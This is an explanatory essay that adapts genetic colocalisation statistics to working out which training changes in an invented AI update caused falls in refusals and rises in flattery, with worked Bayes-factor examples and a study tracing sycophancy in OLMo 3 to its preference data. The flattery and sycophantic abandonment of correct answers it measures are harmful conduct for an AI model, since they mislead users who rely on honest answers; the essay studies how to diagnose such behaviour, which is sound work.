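The posterior probability of a shared cause (H4) is about 92%, and that of distinct causes (H3) is about 2%. With every Bayes factor set to 1, so that only the priors count, H0 has a probability of 50%, H1 and H2 have 20% each, H3 has 6% and H4 has 4%. The company therefore considered distinct causes somewhat more likely than a shared one at first, but after seeing the data, it considered a shared cause about 37 times as likely as distinct ones.

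We can also use the sum for H4 to identify the shared cause. The preference data contributes 30,000 of the 30,008, so if there is a shared cause, it is almost certainly the preference data.

H4 is favoured because the preference data has the highest Bayes factor for both shifts, not because the evidence for each shift is strong. Suppose the flattery results for the preference data and the system prompt were swapped, so that the second row of Bayes factors was 3, 1, 150, 1. The totals for the two behaviours would still be 204 and 155, and the products for H1 and H2 would not change. But the sum for H4 would drop to (200 × 3) + 1 + (2 × 150) + 1 = 902, and the sum for H3 would rise to 31,620 − 902 = 30,718. After weighting by the priors, H3 would have a probability of 0.85 and H4 only 0.05. The company would conclude that the preference data had probably lowered refusals and the system prompt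 had probably raised flattery.

The result also depends on the priors. If the company halves the prior odds of a shared cause to 0.01, the product for H4 falls to 300.08, the total to 353.10 and the posterior probability of H4 to 0.85. The company could also give each change its own priors, for instance if it doubted that temperature could affect flattery. *Coloc* has traditionally treated all variants in a region as equally likely to be causal, but Pullin and Wallace (2025), in *Variant-specific priors clarify colocalisation analysis*, found that variant-specific priors can improve its performance.

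### Liver samples and blood lipids

Teslovich and colleagues studied cholesterol and other blood lipids in more than 100,000 people of European ancestry. They also compared the variants they found with gene activity in liver tissue, and reported 38 cases in which a lipid variant was associated with the activity of a nearby gene. To try out their method, Giambartolomei and colleagues reanalysed these cases using the published lipid results and data from 966 liver samples.

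Their analysis supported a shared variant in 26 of the 38 cases. It strongly favoured distinct variants for six genes, with a posterior probability for H3 above 75%. It also favoured distinct variants in the HLA region, but they advise caution because the region is so variable. Three cases remained doubtful, and in one the liver data showed no significant association. The analysis also identified 14 regions with a probable shared variant that earlier work hadn't reported.

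The clearest reversal concerns *SYPL2*, a gene on chromosome 1. The earlier study had linked its activity in the liver to LDL cholesterol. Variants in the region were strongly associated with both, with p-values around 10⁻¹⁷⁰ for cholesterol and 10⁻¹⁰² for gene activity. But the variant most strongly associated with cholesterol was not the one most strongly associated with *SYPL2* activity, and the posterior probability that distinct variants affected the two was over 99%. A nearby gene, *SORT1*, appeared to share a variant with LDL cholesterol, so Giambartolomei and colleagues consider it the more likely candidate.

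That doesn't entirely rule out *SYPL2*. Removing the effect of the variant most strongly associated with its activity left a weaker association, which did match the cholesterol association, with a posterior probability of 99% for H4. *SYPL2* therefore seems to have at least two causal variants in the region, and it may share the less important one with cholesterol. Because the method allows only one cause per trait, its first result reflected only the strongest association.

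One of the doubtful cases was the gene *ANGPTL3*. The two traits had very similar patterns of association there, but people inherit the variants in such large blocks that 98 of them were strongly associated. The data couldn't show whether the traits shared one of these variants or each had a different one. The posterior probability of H4 was 91% with one prior and 49% with another.

The two methods agreed in 26 of the 38 cases, but this doesn't show how often the new one was right, because nobody knows the true causes in all 38. Simulations are better evidence of accuracy because the researchers decide which variants are causal. With about 1,000 people in the gene-activity data and 10,000 in the lipid data, the method could identify both a single shared variant and two distinct ones with good confidence.

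### Testing for a constant ratio

An older approach, the proportionality test, compares the variants' effects on the two traits. If one variant causes both traits, its neighbours are associated with the traits only because they are correlated with it. A neighbour whose correlation with the causal variant is 0.8 will have 80% of the causal variant's association with each trait. The ratio between the two associations is therefore the same at every variant.

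For example, suppose three variants have effects of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05 on trait 1, all because of the first variant. If that variant also causes trait 2, the effects on trait 2 might be 0.30, 0.24 and 0.15, each three times as large as the effect on trait 1. If the third variant causes trait 2 instead, the effects might be 0.15, 0.18 and 0.30, which are 1.5, 2.25 and 6 times as large.

Estimates contain errors, so the ratios will never be exactly equal. Wallace (2013), in *Statistical Testing of Shared Genetic Control for Potentially Related Traits*, sets out a test by Plagnol and colleagues of whether they differ by more than chance would allow. Let b₁ and b₂ be the lists of estimated effects on the two traits, V₁ and V₂ the variances and covariances of those estimates, and η the supposed ratio of the effects on trait 2 to those on trait 1. The test statistic is

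T² = uᵀ V⁻¹ u, where u = b₁ − b₂/η and V = V₁ + V₂/η²

T² is the squared mismatch between the two lists, relative to the mismatch expected from error alone. The analyst chooses the η that makes T² as small as possible. If the true effects are proportional, this minimum follows a chi-squared distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are variants.

In the invented update, suppose that the preference data lowered refusals by 12 points and did not affect flattery, while the system prompt raised flattery by 12 points and did not affect refusals, with a standard error of 3 for every estimate. For these two changes, b₁ is (12, 0) and b₂ is (0, 12), so u is (12, −12/η) and each estimate contributes a variance of 9 × (1 + 1/η²). The statistic is

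T² = 144 × (1 + 1/η²) / [9 × (1 + 1/η²)] = 16

whatever the value of η. If the effects were truly proportional, a value this large would occur less than once in 10,000 experiments, so the company would reject proportionality. If the preference data had caused both shifts, b₁ and b₂ would both be (12, 0), and T² would be 0 with η = 1.

The proportionality test treats a shared cause as the null hypothesis, the assumption that stands unless the data contradict it. This makes a failure to reject it hard to interpret. If the company had tested so few runs that the standard errors were 12 points, T² in the case of distinct causes would be only 1, and the test wouldn't reject proportionality. Wallace warns that a failure to reject shows only that the data are consistent with a shared causal variant. The Bayesian method distinguishes strong evidence for a shared cause, which raises the probability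 of H4, from a lack of evidence, which leaves the probability on H0, H1 or H2.

The test can also wrongly reject a shared cause if geneticists use only the most strongly associated variants, as they would like to do for greater power. The strongest association in a sample is often an overestimate and may not belong to the causal variant. In Wallace's simulations, choosing variants this way made the test reject truly shared causes more often than the nominal 5% of the time. Wallace proposed averaging over many possible choices, or summarising the region without using the traits. The company would avoid this bias by including all four changes.

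The two methods also test slightly different things when causes are partly shared. If the preference data affect both behaviours and the system prompt adds more flattery, the effects are no longer proportional, and with enough data the test will reject proportionality. Giambartolomei and colleagues point out that this rejection means only that the traits don't share all their causes, and they may still share some. In their simulations of such a case, the Bayesian method gave inconsistent results, with a probability above 0.9 for H4 in close to half of the simulations and for H3 in around a quarter.

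The proportionality test has an advantage over *coloc* if one shift causes the other. *Coloc* allows only one cause per behaviour, but several changes might raise flattery, which might then lower refusals. If refusals fall by half a point for every point that flattery rises, the ratio between the two shifts will be the same for every change that acts through flattery. *Combining evidence from Mendelian randomization and colocalization*, a review of the two approaches, notes that proportionality can hold with several causal variants if they all act mainly on the same earlier trait.

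### Low and high values of H4

A low probability for H4 may mean that the causes are distinct, or only that the data are weak. Suppose the company has the same results for refusals but tested flattery in very few runs, so that the Bayes factors for flattery are 3, 1, 1 and 1. H4 then has a posterior probability of 0.30, and H3 has only 0.15. The largest share, 0.51, belongs to H1, under which none of the four changes affects flattery. It would be wrong to report this as evidence against a shared cause, because the company has hardly any evidence about what caused the flattery.

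Karhunen, Woolf and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating genetic data with biological insight*, recommend adding the probabilities of H3 and H4 as a check. If the sum is above 0.5, both traits probably have a causal variant, and it makes sense to ask whether they share it. Here the sum is 0.45. For a sum below 0.5, they suggest considering H4 divided by the sum, which gives 0.66, but they add that there is little evidence either way if the sum is close to zero.

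The method can need a lot of data. Giambartolomei and colleagues simulated a shared variant that explained 10% of the variation in a gene's activity among 966 people. With lipid measurements from 2,000 people, the variant had to explain almost 2% of the variation in the lipid before the method gave a shared cause (H4) a probability above 80% in nine out of ten simulations.

A high probability for H4 also needs careful interpretation, because Giambartolomei and colleagues describe it as "a measure of correlation, not causality". Several genes in the *SORT1* region appear to depend on the same variant, so all of them have a high H4 probability with LDL cholesterol, though typically only one would be expected to affect it. Similarly, suppose a company wants to know why user complaints have increased. If the new preference data lowered refusals, raised flattery and lengthened answers, each shift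 could have a high H4 probability with the complaints, even a shift that users never noticed.

In the invented update, the company can call the preference data a cause because it switched them on and off independently of everything else. If it had taken the same figures from past releases, H4 would still be 0.92, but the real cause might be an unrecorded change the company usually made at the same time.

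Even with the experiment, H4 does not show how the preference data lowered refusals. The data may have affected refusals and flattery separately, or may have raised flattery, which then lowered refusals. Karhunen and colleagues note that when traits colocalise in genetics, statistics alone cannot distinguish between the two equivalent cases.

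## Do the assumptions of colocalisation hold for an AI model?

The invented company estimated a 92% probability that its new preference data caused both shifts. That figure depends on assumptions that geneticists have tested for years but AI developers have not. A search of AI preprints in October 2026 found no study that applied colocalisation to a model's behaviour. For now, the only way to judge the method is to compare genetics with AI, one assumption at a time.

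### From variants to candidate changes

| In genetics | For an AI model | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Variant | Candidate change | A region can contain thousands of variants, while an update may contain only a handful of changes |
| Trait | Score on a behaviour metric | A developer can cheaply measure many behaviours in each model |
| Person | Separately trained model | Every additional model requires another training run |
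| Variants that people tend to inherit together | Bundled changes | Some people carry one variant without its neighbour, but bundled changes never occur apart |
| People of similar ancestry | Models trained from the same base model | The same change may work differently on another base model |

The small number of models is an obvious difficulty. Giambartolomei and colleagues had data from 966 livers and more than 100,000 blood samples. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) used only 6 adapters for each model, or 18 where the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that fine-tuning adjusts while the model's original parameters stay fixed.

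The method also assumes unrelated people, which rules out using successive releases of one product.

Another advantage of linking traits through genetics is that it avoids reverse causality, as Wallace (2020) notes in *Eliciting priors and relaxing the single causal variant assumption in colocalisation analyses*. High cholesterol doesn't alter the variants a person inherited, but a model's flattery can lead the company to change its training data. The comparison therefore works best when the company turns changes on and off regardless of how the model is behaving.

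### Is the true cause on the list?

Colocalisation can only assign probability to the candidates included in the analysis. Geneticists used to miss many causal variants because their genotyping chips didn't measure them. They now use imputation, which estimates a person's unmeasured variants from nearby measured ones and a reference collection of genomes.

To test the effect of a missing causal variant, Giambartolomei and colleagues simulated data in which two traits shared a causal variant, then repeated the analysis using only the variants on an older, sparser chip. If the chip included the causal variant, losing the others made little difference. If it didn't, the probability of a shared cause (H4) tended to fall and varied much more between simulations, but the probability of distinct causes (H3) stayed low. The lost probability went to the hypotheses in which at least one trait has no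 cause in the region, so the missing variant mostly made the analysis less powerful rather than misleading.

In genetics, a measured variant is usually an imperfect substitute for a missing causal one, so the omission weakens the evidence. An AI developer can't count on such a harmless failure. Suppose the company installed a looser safety filter and a new greeting template when, and only when, it used the new preference data, but listed neither as a candidate. The filter lowers refusals and the template raises flattery. Because the preference data is a perfect substitute for both, it would have a high Bayes factor for both behaviours, and H4 would be high even though two unlisted changes caused the shifts.

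Unlisted causes can also lie outside the model. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports that the same GPT-4o checkpoint answered "yes" to an identical prompt 30.3% of the time on 5 March and 14% of the time on 14 March. The rate was stable within each session. The paper suggests that OpenAI may have changed its safety filtering or other software around the model, but this is a guess. A developer who listed only changes to training would miss a cause of this kind.

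A developer has no reference collection from which to impute a missing change, but it can retest the old checkpoint on the same day as the new one. If the old checkpoint's scores have moved too, something other than the update is responsible. A placebo fine-tune, like the one Ciaperoni and colleagues used, also controls for unlisted causes that come with fine-tuning in general.

### More than one cause per behaviour

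The original method assumes that each trait has at most one causal variant in the region. Wallace calls this assumption convenient rather than realistic. It is no more realistic for an AI model update in which a dataset, a reward model and a system prompt might all affect flattery.

If a trait has several causes, the analysis mostly reflects the strongest one, so it can miss a shared cause. Wallace points out that if two traits have the same two causal variants, but a different one is stronger for each trait, the analysis will favour distinct causes.

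Suppose that in the invented update, the preference data lower refusals by 15 points and raise flattery by 9, while the reward model lowers refusals by 9 and raises flattery by 15. With standard errors of 3 points, a 15-point effect has a Bayes factor of about 5,900 and a 9-point effect has one of about 15.

| | Preference data | Reward model | System prompt | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in refusals | 5,900 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
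| Rise in flattery | 15 | 5,900 | 1 | 1 |

With the company's usual priors, the posterior probability is 99% for H3 and 1% for H4. Yet both changes affect both behaviours, so reversing either change would partly repair both behaviours.

Geneticists have several remedies. One is conditioning, in which the analyst finds the variant with the strongest association, removes its effect statistically and looks for another association in what remains. The analyst then runs a separate colocalisation for every pair of associations, one from each trait, so two associations for one trait and three for the other mean six runs. Conditioning needs data on how strongly the variants are correlated and on the direction of every effect.

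Wallace proposed masking for cases when those details are unavailable. The analyst sets a variant's Bayes factor to 1 if the variant is correlated with another leading variant, so it no longer influences the comparison. In the example above, the company could mask the reward model in both rows and test only the preference data. The rows would become 5,900, 1, 1, 1 and 15, 1, 1, 1, and H4 would rise from 1% to about 70%. Masking the preference data instead gives the same result for the reward model.

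In Wallace's simulations, masking was less accurate than conditioning but better than a single analysis. Masking didn't seem to produce false evidence of a shared cause, but it sometimes favoured distinct causes when the traits shared one and the causal variants were correlated.

Conditioning can also give misleading results. *A more accurate method for colocalisation analysis allowing for multiple causal variants* (Wallace, 2021) gives a simulated example in which variant A caused trait 1, while both A and B caused trait 2, and B had the slightly stronger association with trait 2. The first comparison gave H4 a probability above 80%, because the traits did share A. After the effect of B was removed from trait 2, the second comparison did too. The single cause of trait 1 therefore appeared to match both causes of trait 2.

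Wallace's solution uses SuSiE, short for "sum of single effects". SuSiE describes a trait as the sum of several effects, each caused by one unknown variant, and estimates them all at once. For each effect it can detect, it produces a credible set, a group of variants that contains the causal one with a stated probability, usually 95%. Colocalisation then compares the effects in pairs. In the same example, this method correctly gave H4 a probability above 90% for one comparison and below 1 in 10,000 for the other.

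When SuSiE finds no credible set, usually because the data are weak, Wallace recommends using the original method instead. Using SuSiE with this fallback did at least as well as any other approach in most of the simulations.

A developer with only a few candidate changes can use the exact solution directly. Giambartolomei and colleagues describe this as calculating Bayes factors for sets of variants instead of single ones, which quickly becomes impractical with thousands of variants. But each of the company's four changes can affect neither behaviour, only refusals, only flattery or both, which makes 4⁴ = 256 configurations, and a computer can evaluate them all quickly. Classifying them is harder. In 175 of the 256, at least one change affects both behaviours, but many of these also include a change that affects only one. The company would have to decide beforehand whether to count these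 mixed cases as a shared cause.

### Both behaviours in the same models

Multiplying the two Bayes factors is valid only if the errors in the two sets of results are independent, so Giambartolomei and colleagues assume separate samples. The invented company had separate samples, but few developers would, because once they have paid to train a model, they'll want to measure everything they can in it.

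Measuring both behaviours in the same models lets seed noise affect both results. A seed determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, and models trained on the same data with different seeds can behave somewhat differently. Some seeds might make a model more compliant in general, so that it refuses less and flatters more. If, by chance, more of these seeds end up in the runs with the new preference data, both estimates will be wrong at the same candidate, which looks exactly like a shared cause.

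Suppose that none of the four changes has any effect, but seed noise makes refusals appear to fall by 9 points and flattery appear to rise by 9 points in the runs with the new preference data. Each result has a Bayes factor of about 15. If all the other Bayes factors are 1, the Bayes factor for the preference data as a shared cause is 15 × 15 = 225. The probability of H4 then rises from 4% before the experiment to 45% after it.

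A correct calculation has to include the correlation between the errors, assumed here to be 0.8. If the preference data have no effect, each estimate has a variance of 9 and the two have a covariance of 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. If the data affect both behaviours, each variance rises to 36, as in the original formula, while the covariance stays at 7.2. Each case gives a two-dimensional bell curve, and dividing the height of the second curve by that of the first at the observed estimates gives a Bayes factor of 3.5, not 225. With the other hypotheses corrected in the same way, H4 has a posterior probability of only about 7%.

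Evidence from genetics suggests that the problem may often be less serious. Foley, Staley and colleagues (2021), in *A fast and efficient colocalization algorithm for identifying shared genetic risk factors*, simulated studies in which the same people supplied the data for every trait. Ignoring the overlap gave reasonable results, similar to those from a full correction. Correcting only the Bayes factors for the correlation, and not the priors, gave worse results and tended to split large groups of traits that truly shared a cause.

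Relying on this result for AI models would be risky because the priors are so different. If a geneticist gives a shared cause prior odds of 1 in 100,000, a spurious Bayes factor of 225 makes little difference, since the posterior odds are still only about 0.002. With the company's prior odds of 0.02, the same Bayes factor gives posterior odds of 4.5. Noise can therefore look convincing much more easily when there is a short list of plausible candidates.

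The company could divide its runs between the two behaviours, as before, though its estimates would be somewhat less precise. Or it could train the same version many times with different seeds and measure both behaviours each time. Only the seed differs between these runs, so the correlation between the two scores shows how much noise they share, and the company can include that correlation in the calculation.

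Some genetic tools already allow for overlapping samples, but instead of testing for colocalisation, they estimate local genetic correlation, which is how similarly the variants in one stretch of the genome affect two traits. In *Exploring Similarities and Differences Between Methods*, Darlay, Shah and colleagues (2025) applied four such tools to hypertension paired with each of three other conditions. They found little consistency between the tools, and some regions were identified by only one. In simulations with known causes, a tool called LAVA was the most reliable of the four, but the team still used colocalisation to investigate the regions LAVA had found. These tools are therefore better suited to choosing what to examine than to replacing colocalisation.

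### Effects of similar size

Giambartolomei and colleagues also assume that if a variant affects both traits, the sizes of its two effects are independent. A large effect on cholesterol would then not help predict the size of the variant's effect on a gene's activity. They suggest relaxing this assumption when the traits are closely related, such as the activity of the same gene in different tissues.

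Behaviours in a language model may well be related in this way. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* measured how training on six beliefs changed models' answers at five levels that the training had not covered. A single pattern, scaled separately for each level, fitted the changes as well as five separate patterns did, and the scaling factors were similar, between 0.83 and 1.09. However, the levels were all expressions of the same beliefs, so they are more alike than refusals and flattery are. Each approach also explained only 42% of the variation.

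If related effects tend to be of similar size, the usual calculation understates the evidence for a shared cause when the two estimates agree. Suppose the preference data shift both behaviours by an estimated 12 points, each with a standard error of 3, and the errors are independent. Multiplying the Bayes factors gives about 40,000. If the company knew that any shared cause would affect both behaviours equally, the correct figure would be about 340,000. But if refusals fell by 12 points and flattery didn't change, multiplying would give about 100, while the correct figure would be about 12.

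In this example, assuming independence makes the company too cautious when the shifts match, which is a smaller problem than seed noise. Correlated effects and correlated errors are easy to confuse because both make the estimates move together. The company could tell them apart by repeating the runs with different seeds.

### Changes that always occur together

If the company has always introduced its new preference data and new reward model together, every run contains both or neither, so the two changes must have the same Bayes factors.

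| | Preference data | Reward model | System prompt | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in refusals | 200 | 200 | 1 | 1 |
| Rise in flattery | 150 | 150 | 1 | 1 |

The sum for H4 is (200 × 150) + (200 × 150) + 1 + 1 = 60,002. The two rows total 402 and 302, so the sum for H3 is 402 × 302 − 60,002 = 61,402. The sums are nearly equal because four explanations fit the data equally well: the preference data caused both shifts, the reward model caused both, or each caused one, which can happen in two ways.

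The company then weights the sums by its priors. As before, each pair of distinct causes has prior odds of 0.01. If the prior odds of a shared cause are 0.02, H4 has a posterior probability of 0.64 and H3 has 0.33. If they are 0.01, H4 has 0.47 and H3 has 0.48. The table below also gives the posterior probability of H4 for the earlier experiment, in which the company varied all four changes independently.

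| Prior odds of a shared cause | Chance that a change affecting refusals also affects flattery | H4, changes varied independently | H4, bundled | H3, bundled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 11 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 6 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 3 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 1 in 2 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

Prior odds of 0.01 imply that a change affecting refusals is no more likely than any other change to affect flattery, since the chance is 1 in 11 either way. With those odds, the two explanations are about equally likely given the bundled data. A probability of 0.64 depends on the further assumption that changes tend to have several effects, and the experiment provides no evidence for that assumption.

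More runs of the same kind wouldn't help. If every Bayes factor of 200 or 150 were a hundred times larger, the probabilities with prior odds of 0.02 would settle at about two thirds for H4 and one third for H3. The data can show that the cause or causes lie within the bundle, but the ratio of H4 to H3 then depends only on the priors. Even if the company knew the shifts had a shared cause, it would have no reason to blame the preference data rather than the reward model. Only runs that include one without the other could separate them.

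The company could treat the bundle as a single candidate, with the same priors as any other. The probability of H4 would then rise to 93%. This doesn't contradict the 64%, because H4 would now mean only that something in the bundle affected refusals and something in the bundle affected flattery. The higher figure is useful if the company only wants to know whether to undo the whole bundle.

The gene *ANGPTL3* is a real example of this. Its probability of sharing a variant with LDL cholesterol fell from 91% to 49% under a different prior, so the odds fell from about 10 to 1 to about 1 to 1. The preprint lists three values that Giambartolomei and colleagues tried for the prior probability that a variant affects both traits: 1 in 100,000, 1 in 500,000 and 1 in a million. The highest is ten times the lowest, and the odds also fell about tenfold, so they changed almost in proportion to the prior.

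### Where the priors come from

Despite this sensitivity, most users keep the default priors. Wallace found 60 papers from 2018 that cited the original method, and examined the 25 that applied it to data and were available in full. Of these, 22 used the software's default priors, although they compared very different kinds of traits. Only four considered that a region might contain several causal variants.

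The practice has continued. *Large-scale GWAS meta-analysis of serum antibody levels in healthy individuals* and *Contribution of leukocyte telomere length to cardiovascular disease onset* both use the default values. *Multi-Omics Mendelian Randomization and Clinical Validation Implicate NLRP6* raises the prior probability of a shared variant to five times the default, so that weaker signals can count, and accepts a posterior probability above 0.5. Together, these choices make it considerably easier to find a shared cause.

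The number of candidates matters too, because pairs of distinct causes multiply faster than possible shared causes. With n variants, the prior odds of H3 against H4 are

(n − 1) × p₁ × p₂ / p₁₂

The software's current defaults are 1 in 10,000 for p₁ and p₂ and 1 in 100,000 for p₁₂. With these values, H3 and H4 have equal prior probability in a region of about 1,000 variants, and H3 is three times as likely as H4 at about 3,000. Widening the region therefore raises the prior probability of distinct causes.

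A developer could do the same by describing an update in more detail. With four candidates and the company's priors, H3 is 1.5 times as likely as H4. If the company lists its preference data as 18 separate batches, it has 21 candidates, and H3 becomes 10 times as likely as H4, even though the model hasn't changed. The company can largely prevent this by keeping the expected number of causes across the update fixed, so that each prior shrinks as the list grows. The ratio would then rise only from 1.5 to 1.9.

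Geneticists can base their priors on a large body of results. Wallace estimated how often a variant affects a single trait from gene-activity data and from a catalogue of more than 5,000 association studies, and both supported the default of about 1 in 10,000. The probability that a variant affects both traits was harder to estimate. It can't exceed the probability that the variant affects either one, and it should be higher than if the two effects were independent, because a variant that affects one trait must lie in a functional part of the genome and so is more likely to affect another. Different values within that range led to quite different conclusions. In Wallace's simulations, the default for this second probability sometimes gave too much support to a shared cause when the causes were distinct, and half the default was more reliable.

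No such catalogue exists for AI updates, but companies could start their own. OpenAI's practice of testing many adjustments independently before combining them would produce suitable records. If 12 of 100 past adjustments had changed refusals and 3 of those 12 had also changed flattery, the company could roughly estimate that an adjustment that changes refusals has a 1 in 4 chance of also changing flattery. However, past adjustments might differ from the latest ones.

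Wallace advises analysts to justify the values they choose and to report how the conclusion changes across a plausible range. This takes little effort, because the Bayes factors stay the same and only the weights change. In the invented update, the conclusion would hold across the whole range in the table if the changes varied independently. If the changes were bundled, the company would need to believe already that many changes affect both behaviours before it could conclude that a shared cause was more likely than not.

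### More than two behaviours

A company that notices longer answers as well as changes in refusals and flattery could compare the three behaviours in pairs, but the results might conflict. HyPrColoc, a method from Foley and colleagues, analyses many traits together and groups those that share a cause into clusters. It might put refusals and flattery in one cluster and leave answer length out.

Checking every configuration quickly becomes impossible, because Q variants and m traits have (Q + 1)ᵐ configurations. Ten traits and 1,000 variants would have about 10³⁰. Foley and colleagues approximate the probability that all the traits share one cause by multiplying the probability that every trait has an association somewhere in the region by the probability that these associations come from the same variant. Both are easy to calculate. If the result is too low, the algorithm splits the traits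 into smaller clusters and repeats the calculation. It can analyse 100 traits and 1,000 variants in about a second.

Adding traits can help identify the cause. In simulations where all the traits shared a causal variant, increasing the number of traits made the method pick the right variant up to twice as often. It also rarely forced an unrelated trait into a group. When 99 traits shared a variant and the hundredth had a different one, the median probability that all 100 shared a cause was practically zero.

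These simulations used 10,000 people per trait. The method has the same weaknesses as the version for two traits. Its accuracy fell by as much as 38% when some traits had extra causes, though clusters with a high posterior probability remained reliable. It also sometimes added a trait to the wrong cluster when causal variants were almost perfectly correlated, which is the genetic equivalent of bundled changes.

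The priors matter even more with many traits. Raising the chance that a variant affecting one trait also affects a second from 2% to 5% makes a shared cause for ten traits about 2,000 times as likely before any data are seen. A developer who measured ten behaviours in the same few models would also have the same seed noise in all ten sets of results. HyPrColoc would therefore be most useful to a company with many independent runs, and for finding groups of behaviours to study further.

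### Interacting changes and individual parameters

None of these extensions deals directly with changes whose effects depend on one another. Suppose refusals fall by 12 points when a training run uses both the new preference data and the new reward model, but don't fall at all when it uses only one of them. If the company switches each change on in half of its runs, independently of the other, each will appear to lower refusals by 6 points on average. With a standard error of 3, the Bayes factor for each is only 2.2, which would be little evidence for either. With conditioning or SuSiE, the company would be looking for two separate effects that add together.

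The company could add a fifth candidate for the combination, counted as present only when both changes are. Adding every pair this way is manageable for four changes, which form six pairs, but 20 changes form 190, and most companies couldn't afford enough runs to tell them all apart. Giambartolomei and colleagues found that their method often succeeds when a variant acts only in people who carry two copies of it, even though the calculation assumes that each copy adds the same amount. That is encouraging, but it concerns the dose of a single cause, not an interaction between two.

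A model's parameters would probably make poor variants, even though they are the closest thing it has to a genome. Fine-tuning can alter billions of parameters at once, and their effects depend on one another. All the alterations in a single run occur together, and a developer comparing runs would have perhaps a few dozen models to separate billions of candidates. Masking every parameter correlated with the leading one could remove most of them, and conditioning would soon run out of data.

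SuSiE would work no better, because it assumes a limited number of separable effects. If a behaviour depends on many tiny alterations, like Thomson's overlapping causes of test scores, there may be no separable effects to find. The method is more promising for a dozen documented changes. If two of them were always bundled, SuSiE would put both in the same credible set, and the developer would know which two changes to train separately from each other.

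## Can retraining or data tracing find the responsible change?

Retraining can separate the effects of changes that a developer introduced together. In a factorial experiment, the developer trains a version of the model for every combination of the changes, keeps everything else the same, and measures both behaviours in each version. If the results show that a new dataset is responsible, the developer can use training-data attribution to look for the examples in it that influenced the behaviours most.

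### Retraining with and without each change

Suppose another invented company updated its assistant with new preference data and a new reward model. It later trains all four possible versions and gets these results:

| Version | Flattery | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 10% | 40% |
| New data only | 12% | 25% |
| New reward model only | 13% | 40% |
| Both changes | 30% | 25% |

Refusals depend only on the data. They fall by 15 points with the new data, whichever reward model the company uses. Flattery depends mainly on the combination. The new data alone add 2 points and the new reward model alone adds 3, so if the effects added up, the version with both would flatter in 15% of conversations. It actually flatters in 30%, and the extra 15 points are the interaction between the two changes. This could happen if, for example, the new data taught the assistant to compliment users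 occasionally and the new reward model scored those compliments highly.

The new data is a shared cause in the sense that removing it from the full update would bring refusals back to 40% and cut flattery from 30% to 13%. But adding it to the old version would raise flattery by only 2 points, which is below a 5-point threshold. Anyone claiming that a change affects a behaviour should therefore state what the rest of the update contained.

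Testing each change separately before combining them, as OpenAI often does, would have missed this problem. Removing each change on its own from the finished update reveals it but overstates the combined effect. The two removals lower flattery by 17 and 18 points, a total of 35, although it rose by only 20.

Each version needs several training runs, because the random seed alone can change how often a behaviour appears. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, trained a small Qwen model three times, changing only the random seed. A behaviour the training was designed to produce appeared in 100%, 40% and 70% of the answers to 20 test prompts.

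Suppose flattery has a standard deviation of 3 points between seeds, and the company trains five models of each version. The standard error is then about 1.3 points for the average effect of the new data and 2.7 points for the interaction, which is a difference between two differences. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the average effect would take four times as many runs. An interaction of 15 points would still be clear with five models of each version, but one of 3 points could easily be noise.

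The number of versions doubles with every added change, so four changes need 16 versions and ten need 1,024. Changes to the system prompt or temperature add no training runs, and the developer can start each run from the last checkpoint before the update.

A fractional design also saves money by training only some of the combinations, but it can be misleading when changes interact. Suppose the company also has a new greeting template that affects nothing. To study three changes with four runs, it includes the template only in the version with neither of the other changes and the version with both. Flattery averages 20% in the two versions with the template and 12.5% in the two without it, so the template appears to add 7.5 points.

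### Finding the source of sycophancy in OLMo 3

Because the developers of the OLMo 3 model published its data and intermediate checkpoints, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) could run experiments of this kind in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They measured how often a 7-billion-parameter version gave up a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training stage that uses pairs of answers to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO needs no separate reward model.

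The DPO data had two main parts of 125,000 pairs each. In one part, a large Qwen model wrote all the chosen answers and a small one wrote all the rejected answers. In the other, GPT-4.1 selected the answers from a pool of 23 models. Training on the first part alone brought the rate to 35%. Training on the second part alone produced less than half of the full dataset's increase. The first part was therefore enough to produce the whole shift, and the effects of the two parts were not additive.

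Blank and colleagues then swapped the labels in the first part, so that training favoured the small model's answers. The rate fell to 0.6%. The swap is a particularly good control because it left the prompts and answers unchanged.

The increase in sycophancy also depended on the training method. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers produced less than half of DPO's increase, while six other methods that compare chosen and rejected answers produced at least as much. The data and the method therefore interacted, much as the data and the reward model do in the invented update. The large Qwen model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one, and Blank and colleagues argue that the new model learned this difference. In 15 further runs with different pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's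 rate.

This is strong evidence about one behaviour. To find out whether the same data also lowered refusals, a developer would have to measure refusals in those retrained models.

### Dividing the increase between the changes

The Shapley value is one way to work out how much of the 20-point rise in flattery each change caused. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members. It averages each change's contribution over every possible order of making the changes. The new data add 2 points if they come first and 17 if they come second, an average of 9.5. The reward model adds 3 or 18, an average of 10.5. The shares always sum to the total, in this case 20. For refusals, the data account for all 15 points of the fall and the reward model for none.

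The flattery shares don't show the interaction. They would be exactly the same if the effects simply added up, with flattery at 10%, 19.5%, 20.5% and 30% in the four versions. Removing the new data would then leave flattery at 20.5%, but in the company's real update it would leave only 13%. Someone who saw only the shares would expect either reversal to remove about half of the 20-point increase, when either would remove at least 17 points. The company should report all four results along with the shares.

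*Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) applies Shapley values to the broader question of why a quantity's distribution differs between two datasets. The method starts with a causal graph, which shows which variables directly affect which others. Each variable's mechanism is its probability distribution given its direct causes. The method replaces the old mechanisms with the new ones one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effect of each replacement.

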